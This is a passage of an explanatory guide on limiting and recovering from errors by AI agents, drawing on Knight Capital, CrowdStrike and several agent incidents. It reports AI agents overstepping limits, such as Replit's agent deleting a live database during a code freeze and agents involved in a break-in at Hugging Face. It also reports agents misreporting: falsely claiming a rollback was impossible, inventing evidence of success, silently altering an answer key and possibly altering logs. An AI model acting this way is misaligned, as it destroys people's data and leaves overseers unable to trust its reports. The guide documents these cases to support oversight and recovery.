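One solution is to audit a random sample. If a person checks 500 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions and the error rate is 0.1 per cent, they will find an error about every other day. Multiplying the number of errors they find by 20 gives an estimate of the total. At a minute per check, the audit takes more than eight hours a day. For this reason, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget, alongside money and risk. Programs can do much of the checking, which leaves people to audit the final actions and whatever the programs can't judge.

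The checks can fail silently too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of an agent system in regular use, describes 67 checks that had been running on empty text for months. A check with nothing to examine finds no errors, so its results look the same as those for an agent that makes none. The researchers now plant violations to confirm that each check can find them.

### What the large companies report

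AI Operator is an agent that responds to alerts about Google's own services. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that it repairs minor incidents by itself and asks for approval before critical operations. It must send each repair to a separate control system, which makes a trial run, confirms that an incident is open and looks for conflicting actions. If the risk seems high, the control system overrides the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer. Engineers can also pause every agent at once with a "Red Button".

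Microsoft is more cautious with Azure SRE Agent. The agent can read data freely, but it needs approval for every change and can't delete anything. The company is building a system that would assess each change by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and let the agent make low-risk changes without approval. Microsoft expects better models to make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't expect the remaining mistakes to do less damage.

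There are few measurements of how well any of this works. Google compared incidents with and without an AI-written hypothesis about the cause, and found that the hypothesis cut the average time to contain them by 10 per cent. Dashboards that gather evidence automatically cut that time by about 44 per cent for the incidents they cover. People made the repairs in both cases, so the figures measure the value of AI assistance, not of limits on agents. Google says AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents but does not say how many of its actions were wrong. Microsoft describes four mishaps without giving the number of runs, and AWS recommends its scheme without reporting any results.

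### From read-only to full permission

An operator can combine these tools in a plan that gives an agent more permissions in stages. AWS starts every agent with read-only access, however well it did in tests. It promotes agents slowly but demotes them immediately. An agent also needs a higher score to enter a level than to stay there, so that it doesn't keep switching between levels. If one agent passes a task to another, the lower of their two permission levels applies.

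The plan below is for an objective of 99.9 per cent. The operator should apply it separately to each type of action, because an agent that labels tickets well may still be bad at refunds. The counts come from the 3/n rule and assume independent actions.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When to move up | When to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only | Read data and propose actions | 300 proposals without an error | Suspend access if it reads or discloses data it should not |
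| 2. Approved changes | Make changes after a person approves them | 3,000 changes without an error, counting those the reviewer stopped; reviewers catch planted errors; someone has tested the undo | Reviewers reject more than 1 per cent of proposals as wrong |
| 3. One cell | Make undoable changes alone in one cell, under a rate limit | 30 days within the error budget, including errors found by audit | The budget runs out, a breaker opens or a check stops working |
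| 4. All cells | Make undoable changes alone everywhere, and compensable ones up to a set sum | A clean record on the final action in question, long enough for the harm it could do | As in stage 3 |
| 5. Full permission | Take that final action alone, after an independent check | | One wrong final action, or one that only the check stopped |

The agent should move back to an earlier stage automatically, and a person should decide when it moves up again. A new model, instruction or tool returns the agent to stage 3, or to stage 2 for final actions, even if the old version never made an error.

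The last stage requires a longer record of clean actions when an error would cost more. After n clean actions, the expected harm of the next one is at most about 3/n times the harm of an error. If a wrong email to a customer costs a firm $200, then after 3,000 clean emails the expected harm is at most about 20 cents per email, which many firms would accept. If a wrong deletion costs $500,000, the same record leaves an expected harm of up to $500 per deletion, so paying a person to approve each one is cheaper.

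## Recovery windows at machine speed: Knight Capital and after

A limit protects a firm only if it stops the agent in time. Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, had set a $2 million limit on one account but had not connected it to its trading software. On 1 August 2012, the limit therefore did not stop a faulty program from running up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes. The program contained no language model, but it acted far faster than people could supervise it, as an AI agent can.

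### Old code on one of eight servers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the loss. Its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, settled the case. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to the stock exchanges. SMARS split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these out until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. An older function in the program, Power Peg, had worked in a similar way, with a counter that tracked when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even once the customer's order was complete.

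In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight copied the code to its eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. An order with the flag would now trigger the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

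Knight had released the code in stages, which is good practice. But the exchange's programme had not yet begun, so staff had little chance during those stages to see how the code handled real orders.

### Ninety-seven emails before the opening

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

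Knight therefore had 89 minutes to find the missed server and copy the code to it at almost no cost. The error remained latent only because nobody read the messages that revealed it.

Even when people receive an alert, it may not stop anything. The SEC's 2010 proposal *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* describes a case in which an exchange warned the brokerage firm Southwest Securities during the day that a client was trading far beyond its credit limit. The client kept trading until the end of the day, and Southwest reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million.

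### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders and did not stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy.

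Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS continued to trade.

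In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a natural step because undoing the latest change often works. But the new code was fine, and removing it left Power Peg in place on those servers, so further orders set off the same fault there.

A rollback can itself be a mistake, because it returns a program to an earlier version without changing the program's inputs or surroundings. At Knight, incoming orders still carried the flag, which the old Power Peg code handled differently from the new code. An agent faces a similar mismatch when its context is rolled back but its files are not. Knight could have stopped the flow of orders before changing anything, or removed the new code from one server and watched what happened.

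The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), based on interviews with trading firms, brokers and exchanges, describes another firm that, like Knight, caused further trouble while fixing a problem. The firm lost control of a trading program twice, and the second incident came from a bug introduced while correcting the first.

Stopping SMARS did not end the losses, because Knight still had to get rid of the shares. Its own buying had pushed up many prices, and The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) attributes the loss to selling those shares back at lower prices. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that Knight later put the cost of the error at $461.1 million. Selling the shares was a very large compensating action, and it cost Knight about 7 cents for every dollar of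 unwanted positions.

### How fast the damage grew

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes comes to about $10 million a minute. The positions grew faster still:

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

These positions collected in the account with the $2 million limit. If Knight had linked that limit to an automatic stop, the stop would have triggered in about a second.

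This assumes that the positions grew evenly and all counted towards the account's limit. Growth was probably slower at first, because only one server was faulty until the technicians removed the code from the others. But even at a tenth of the average rate, the program would have reached the limit in about eight seconds.

A real stop also takes time to work, and orders already sent may still go through. If the stop had taken effect after ten seconds, Knight would have built up about $25 million of unwanted positions at the average rate. Selling them off at a loss of 7 cents on the dollar would have cost about $1.7 million, and probably less, because smaller trades move prices less.

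The SEC had done a similar calculation in its 2010 proposal. It imagined a program that sent 1,000 faulty orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### The recovery window in clock time

The greatest loss under a rate limit depends on how long it takes to stop the agent. That time has three parts, and it helps to estimate them separately:

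damage = harm per action × actions per minute × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

This gives the damage done by the time the agent stops. Whether anyone can reverse it depends on the recovery window:

time to notice + time to decide + time to undo ≤ recovery window

Measuring recovery windows in steps, as in the command-line runs, helps designers place checks, but a supervisor needs to know their length in minutes or seconds. Each action's window starts when the agent takes that action, so if an agent repeats an error for an hour, the chance to undo the earliest actions runs out first.

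Suppose an agent normally issues a $50 refund every five minutes, and a fault makes it issue four wrong ones a minute. The payment provider holds each refund for 30 minutes, during which the firm can cancel it. Five minutes after the fault begins, an alarm alerts the person on duty, who takes ten minutes to respond and another ten to decide that the refunds are wrong. Stopping the agent takes one minute. Cancelling the refunds takes another 14, and they are all cancelled together at the end of that time.

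Now suppose the firm adds an automatic limit of $500 in refunds in any ten minutes. The agent reaches the limit after ten wrong refunds, and this blocks any more and sets off the alarm. The person takes just as long to respond and decide, but needs only two minutes to cancel the ten refunds.

| | Person on call only | Automatic limit, then the person |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Minute 5 | Minute 2.5 |
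| Agent stops | Minute 26 | Minute 2.5 |
| Wrong refunds issued | 104 ($5,200) | 10 ($500) |
| Cancellation finished | Minute 40 | Minute 24.5 |
| Refunds too old to cancel | 40 ($2,000) | None |

The limit reduces the damage and makes all of it reversible, because the person has less to undo. A faster stop button that cut the time to stop from a minute to a second would have prevented only four refunds, since nearly all the delay came from noticing the error and deciding to stop.

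The difference grows with the agent's speed. Forty copies with the same fault would issue $208,000 of wrong refunds before the person stopped them, but a limit shared by all the copies would still keep the total to $500. Some errors happen too fast for a person to stop. The deletion of PocketOS's database took about nine seconds.

Staff at Knight noticed the positions almost immediately, so they must have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. A firm can decide in advance by writing down the conditions under which anyone on duty should stop the agent, even if they don't yet know what is wrong. If a program can measure those conditions, it can stop the agent itself.

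### A rule that was already in force

American brokers already had to have automatic limits under the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and brokers had to follow from July 2011. The rule requires controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm past a preset amount of capital or looks like an error or a duplicate. Firms must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

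Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but they had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself failed. Many of the controls checked orders before they entered SMARS, and nothing compared the orders coming out with those that had gone in. SMARS had a price cap, but it did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

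A firm can make the same mistake with an agent by carefully checking the user's request but not the agent's tool calls. The last control should sit between the agent and the system it changes, where the control can count the actions the agent takes.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

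In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the Market Access Rule. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that still set such limits at unreasonable levels for their business, and others that had no adequate procedure for changing limits during the day or ensuring that temporary changes ended. An agent's limits need the same attention, since a limit raised for one busy afternoon may still be in place a year later.

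### Kill switches and price bands

A kill switch stops all of a firm's trading, or a large part of it, at once. In September 2012, the Industry Working Group (2012), which included exchanges, brokers and investors, proposed that every exchange have one for each firm that trades there. The exchange would add the value of the shares a firm owned to the value of the shares it owed, so a firm that owned $600 of one stock and owed $400 of another would have an exposure of $1,000.

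The exchange would alert the firm at set percentages of its limit, and the firm could raise the limit if it had a good reason. If the firm reached the limit, the exchange would cut it off. Trading could resume only after an authorised person at the firm had confirmed it verbally with the exchange. The group thought, based on early data, that this would have helped in recent incidents. By December, exchanges in America and Europe were starting to put such systems in place, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*.

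Under this proposal, each exchange would count only its own trades, so a firm active on ten exchanges could come close to the limit on all of them without setting off any switch. Chicago Fed researchers found that sometimes nobody had a complete view of a firm's positions. An agent that spends money through several services presents the same problem, and the harness may be the only component able to add up the total.

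The stock market also had automatic pauses, which are similar to circuit breakers in software. Exchanges had introduced them after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's news item, reports that Mary Schapiro, the head of the SEC, credited them with limiting the impact of Knight's error by pausing trading in some stocks. The Industry Working Group was less positive, pointing out that prices had moved too little overall to trigger the pauses before Knight had done significant harm.

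Price bands later replaced these pauses. A band prevents trades more than a set percentage above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. According to the SEC, the percentage is 5, 10 or 20 for most stocks, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds. The SEC had approved the bands two months before Knight's error, as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) reported, but they took effect only in April 2013. FINRA explained that they would at first apply only from 9:45, which would have left out the first 15 minutes of Knight's trading. In 2019 the SEC approved the exchanges' plan to make the bands permanent.

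Price bands would have caught only part of the problem. Knight's trades helped move the price by more than 10 per cent in 37 of the 154 stocks. The fault was much more obvious from the number of orders and the size of the positions than from prices. The Chicago Fed suggested limits on both, and on how much a firm can lose. One exchange told the Fed's researchers that it could detect a runaway program that moved prices but not one that slowly built a position.

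An agent's automatic stops react only to what they measure. A cap on spending will not stop an agent that sends thousands of wrong emails, so a firm needs a limit for each kind of harm the agent could do.

### Why most of Knight's trades stood

Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but a trading firm cannot rely on them to undo its mistakes. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades made at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price. They chose that threshold after the crash, and traders complained that they had not known which trades would be cancelled.

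The SEC order *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (September 2010) approved fixed thresholds for cancelling erroneous trades. In an incident with 20 or more stocks, where no automatic pause applies, exchanges cancel only trades priced at least 30 per cent away from a reference price. They can depart from the usual thresholds when an exchange's own system fails, but not when a trader's does. They should normally act within 30 minutes of detecting the error.

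The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported that Schapiro later defended the decision not to cancel more trades, saying there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes.

Cancelling more trades would have harmed other people. A trader who sold shares to Knight might already have bought something else to balance the sale. If the exchange cancelled only the sale, the trader would be left with a risk they had not chosen. Similarly, restoring an old version of a file erases any edits a colleague has made since.

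So most of Knight's trades had no recovery window. They were final immediately, and Knight could only compensate for them with further trades. Anyone who runs an agent that deals with banks, shops or exchanges should find out beforehand which transactions the other side will reverse, and for how long. In 2005, a trader at the Japanese firm Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. Under the exchange's rules, nobody could cancel the resulting trade. The SEC's 2010 proposal points out that a program comparing the order with the current price would have blocked the order.

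### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

Stopping an error quickly does not guarantee a quick recovery. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. It released the update at 04:09 Universal Time and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 devices a minute over the 78 minutes.

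CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes to an update that told the software to read the 21st item in a list that had only 20. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to look it up. The program that checked each update before release also missed it because it assumed that the list had 21 items.

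Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Repairing a machine meant starting it in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and deleting the faulty file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes. Firms that could not automate this had to do it by hand on each affected computer, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

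More than 97 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, the programs it installs on customers' computers, were online again by 24 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The share reached about 99 per cent on 29 July, which is within normal week-to-week variation. CrowdStrike had stopped the error in 78 minutes, but undoing it took about ten days.

CrowdStrike had not released this type of update in stages. If it had sent the update to 1 per cent of these machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced staged releases, with a wait between stages, and lets customers choose when and where updates arrive.

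Repair took so long because the error had disabled the usual way of delivering a fix. An agent can cause the same problem by changing a server's network settings or login system and locking itself out. Recovery tools should therefore not depend on anything the agent can break. They could, for example, use a separate connection with its own login details.

Microsoft has built tools of this kind for Windows. One lets a computer that will not start connect to the internet and look for a fix. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, points out that Microsoft has to publish the fix first and that the tool does not roll anything back.

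Another tool, Microsoft's point-in-time restore, returns the whole computer, including the user's files, to an earlier state. It became generally available in 2026 (Campus Technology, *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11*, 2026). Vargas (2025), in *Scalable Windows Resiliency with new recovery tools*, writes that the computer keeps restore points for at most 72 hours and that a rollback may not produce a working system. The tool therefore can't undo an error that goes unnoticed for four days, and a rollback erases anything the user saved on the computer after the restore point.

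### The cost of stopping automatically

An automatic stop will sometimes halt an agent that is working properly. The refund limit would do so if a shop cancelled a concert and the agent correctly refunded 40 tickets. The stop is worth having if

false stops per year × cost of each < serious faults per year × loss prevented in each

Suppose a trading firm's limit stops it wrongly once a month, costing $5,000 each time, or $60,000 a year. If the limit would prevent a $460 million loss from a fault, it pays for itself even if such a fault happens only once in 7,000 years. The refund limit would prevent the loss of $2,000 in refunds that would otherwise be too old to cancel. If it stopped the agent wrongly every week and each stop cost $100 in staff time, the false stops would cost $5,200 a year, so the limit would be worth having only if such a fault happened about three times a year or more.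 If faults are rarer than that, the firm using the agent should raise the limit or find a better sign of trouble.

When the SEC discussed kill switches with trading firms in October 2012, the firms worried about false alarms. They wanted several thresholds, and time to explain themselves before an exchange cut them off, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, an account by the trade association SIFMA. But explaining delays the decision, and at the average rate of Knight's error, a two-minute phone call would have allowed another $300 million of unwanted positions. Early warnings work well for errors that build up over hours, but a fast error will pass the warning level and the limit at almost the same time.

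FINRA's guidance describes hard blocks, which reject an order, and soft blocks, which hold it until a staff member reviews it and records a reason for releasing it. For an agent, a soft block suits actions that can wait. For example, it could hold the concert refunds for ten minutes with little inconvenience to the customers. Like permission prompts, it works less well if too many actions trigger it.

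Some systems are unsafe when they stop. The CrowdStrike update did its harm by halting computers, and the effects were widespread because many of them ran critical services. An agent can also leave a system in a dangerous state by stopping partway through a task. If it is moving a customer database to a new server and halts after shutting down the old one, customers may have no service until somebody finishes the move.

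The firm therefore has to decide how to stop the agent in each task. For refunds, the harness can block the next one. For the database, it should let the agent finish or reverse the current step, block the next one and then call a person. If the agent controls something that has to keep running, such as the cooling in a server room, a simpler program with fixed settings should take over.

The people who repair the damage must also be able to work while the agent is stopped. Knight had to keep trading to get rid of its unwanted shares, so a switch that blocked every order from the firm would have blocked the repair too. A firm can avoid this by removing the agent's permission to make changes while keeping a separate account for staff. The firm should test the stop in the middle of a task, because a test on an idle agent will not show what the agent leaves half finished.

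## Responding when an agent has caused an incident

Limits and automatic stops reduce the damage an agent can do, but some errors will still get through. The order of work after one is:

1. Stop the agent and all its copies.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Preserve the logs and the damaged state.
4. Find out what you can still restore, and until when.
5. Restore it to a separate place.
6. Verify the result.
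7. Tell the people affected.
8. Review the incident.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends that firms specify the recovery procedure when they deploy an agent, because people improvise badly after an incident. Official guidance for AI incidents is still at an early stage. The US standards institute NIST updated its general incident response guide in 2025, and Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still discussing how to adapt it to AI.

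### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

People may let an agent keep running even after an alarm. In June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Stopping one process may leave others running, because the agent may have started more agents or left jobs in a queue. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore advises firms to revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic and freeze queues. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation should extend to every credential derived from the agent's own, including those of its sub-agents. Revocation takes effect only once it reaches the service that accepts the credential, so somebody should check that the old credential no longer works.

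A draft playbook by AI Investigations suggests revoking credentials at the service first, then suspending the agent's process instead of killing it. The playbook is unsigned, but the advice makes sense because revocation stops every copy of the agent that uses the same key, and a suspended process keeps its memory, which investigators can copy.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident. If the damage is still spreading, the firm should cut off the agent's access first, but still make the copies before cleaning anything up. Resetting the agent's memory can destroy the only record of the input that led to the error. Running the agent again can't replace that record, because a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice.

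Logs can disappear later too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, under agreements with some customers, stored nothing. A firm should ask its provider on the first day to keep the relevant records. It also needs its own copy where the agent can't change it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did.

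### Restoring, checking and telling people

The next job is to list every copy that might hold the lost data, with its date and the time it expires. Replit, whose agent builds apps from written requests, keeps 7 days of history for live databases on the Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans (Replit, *Data recovery*). A customer who downgrades from Pro to Core during an incident could lose the copy they need.

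Restoring over the live system can erase work that people have done since the error, and it destroys the damaged state that investigators need. Restoring to a separate copy avoids both problems, but the restored parts still have to match. On Replit, for example, the live database and the app's code are restored separately, so the user has to return both to the same moment.

Checks after an incident often cover only the restored data. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes repairing a damaged object from repairing whatever came from it. If an agent enters wrong prices in a catalogue, correcting the catalogue does not correct those prices in invoices already sent, last month's sales report or a note in the agent's memory. Anyone who claims a full recovery should state what they could not check. The agent's own report is not enough to confirm a recovery, since agents sometimes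 invent evidence of success after failing.

Firms have reason to tell people about an incident before they know its cause, because customers can use even a partial account to protect themselves and the law may set a deadline. All 50 American states have their own laws on notifying people of data breaches, and the EU has separate rules for personal data, finance and critical infrastructure, so the Coalition for Secure AI advises getting legal help. Contact with other firms can reveal the cause. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its agents were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

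### Replit: the rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters before the deletion.

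The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already said that a rollback reverses database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had little basis for its answer.

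Trying the restore saved the data. The most damaging decision came before the incident, when Replit used a single database for both development and live data, so any experiment could affect real records. Replit responded by separating the two automatically and giving the agent access to the documentation. Its chief executive also promised a refund and a review, according to NDTV. The Stack doubted that such a new app should be called "production", and noted that Lemkin had not published the full sequence of prompts. Without it, outsiders cannot work out what led to the deletion.

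### DataTalks.Club: the clean-up that deleted the site

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free technical courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up another website on 26 February 2026. The agent worked with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a "state file". Claude Code recommended a separate Terraform project for the new site, but Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month by having both sites share one.

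The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and started creating it again. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the new state file with the one describing the live site. The agent then proposed deleting everything listed in that file with a single command because that would be simpler.

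Grigorev had not noticed the replacement and let the command run. At about 11 p.m., it deleted the live system, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. It also deleted the automatic backups.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. Support staff replied in about 40 minutes and found a backup that was invisible to him. They restored it about a day after the deletion. Grigorev then rebuilt the database and counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers. (A count like this is more useful if you also know what it was before the incident.)

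Quickly contacting AWS saved the data, although, as with PocketOS, the customer had no reason to count on the provider's hidden copy. The most damaging step was letting the agent clean up the duplicates with the same permissions it had when it created them. The duplicates were a nuisance, and removing them could have waited until morning. Knight's failed rollback was also a repair that spread the damage.

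Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, a program restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and runs a query to confirm that it works. The agent may draft changes, but Grigorev reviews them and runs the commands.

### Why an agent's account of its error is weak evidence

Replit's agent explained the deletion by saying it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score the disaster, it gave 95 out of 100, Tom's Hardware reported. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", according to Fortune, although the project was nine days old.

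When a model is asked why it did something, it writes an answer that fits the question and the record of the run, without replaying the computation that chose the action. The answer may be right, but it would probably sound just as convincing if it were wrong. People do something similar. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people gave plausible reasons for their choices that did not match how they had made them.

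Models also readily defend errors. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three models explained 20 plainly wrong actions by another agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each confidently justified 16 of them, and Gemini justified 19. The test was small and the models are old, but it shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence that an action was right.

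Even a true statement about what a model knew may not explain its action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a small model moving around a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked, then chose it anyway.

The October 2026 study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* looked at explanations that models gave after learning they were wrong. Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to match three short exam answers to the writers' ages and genders. After 603 of the sessions, the researcher revealed the correct matches and asked each model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, and 68 of its 114 explanations mentioned stereotyping. Yet when the models saw the answers without any background, it had the highest average confidence of the six, 88 per cent, and the lowest accuracy, 23 per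 cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

The study did not test whether the explanations improved later behaviour, because each session started afresh and no model could use an earlier explanation. It found that the model with the most articulate diagnosis had the worst judgement. The study used only three texts on one topic in one language, counted words instead of rating the explanations, and did not involve agents taking actions.

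The reasoning an agent wrote before it acted is better evidence, because it could have influenced the action. But Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Asking for reasons can also change the decision. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking models to explain before choosing changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices, so an agent that has to justify every step in a rerun may not repeat the original error.

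Investigators should save the record before they question the agent, and then treat its answers as leads to verify. They can check the logs to confirm what it did, and attempt a restore to confirm what it says is recoverable. To test its explanation of why it acted, they need to run an experiment. For example, if they suspect that an ambiguous instruction caused the error, they can run the agent from a copy of the state just before the error, 20 times with the original wording and 20 times with clearer wording, and compare how often it makes the error.

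### A review without blame

Reliability engineers try to review incidents without blaming anyone, because people who fear punishment have a reason to leave things out. They ask why each decision seemed reasonable at the time and what allowed the error to do so much damage. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where the rules require people to report incidents and avoid punishing those who do.

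Blaming the agent is no more useful. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" hides the causes that engineers need to find, such as excessive permissions or a badly configured network. Naming a single "root cause" can hide them too. Fortune (2026) attributed the DataTalks.Club deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake alone would only have left some duplicates. Grigorev says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he also switched off the agent's permission checks and approved the final command, and that he does not blame the agent.

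Ezell and colleagues trace incidents through a chain of causes, from how developers built and configured the agent, to what it encountered during the task, to where its handling of the task went wrong. The DataTalks.Club incident had a cause of each kind, and each suggests a different fix. The agent could run commands without approval, an archive put the live site's state file in the agent's working folder, and the agent treated the file as a list of duplicates.

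A review of an agent's error needs some records that an ordinary one does not:

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Full input, including standing instructions, the request, retrieved documents and memory | What information the agent had |
| Permissions, and the account behind each tool call | Why the system allowed the action |
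| Every tool call with its raw result, and the tool's state before and after | What happened, and whether a tool misled the agent |
| Approvals, and what the approver could see | Whether a person could have caught the error |
| Times of the error, first alarm, stop and restore | Where the response lost time |

These records often contain personal data, so the firm should keep the full version under restricted access and share only what others need. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems' logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for damage that builds up slowly.

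The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding the review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident and giving every follow-up action an owner and a deadline. *SoK* adds that the firm should turn the incident into a test that future versions of the agent must pass.

### When the agent may help with the repair

AI can read thousands of log entries quickly. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face used its own open-source models to help contain a break-in by OpenAI's agents and reconstruct what had happened.

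The results still need checking. AI tools used in the exam-answer study invented a quotation and a summary of a code review, and changed the answer key without saying so. The researcher caught each error by hand. An investigating agent should therefore cite the log entry behind each finding, so that a program can confirm the entry exists and a person can judge whether it supports the finding. Logs may contain text that an attacker planted to mislead an AI reader, so the agent should work in isolation on a read-only copy.

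A fresh session or another model is a better choice for the repair than the session that caused the damage, because that session's input may still contain the wrong assumption. The new agent can search for backups, draft the timeline and propose commands. It may run those commands on a restored copy once the investigators understand the cause and have saved the evidence. A person should run any command that touches the live system or the last remaining backup, after reading a list of exactly what it will change. Even with a repair plan, the best model in *SecondChance* often failed to complete a recovery.
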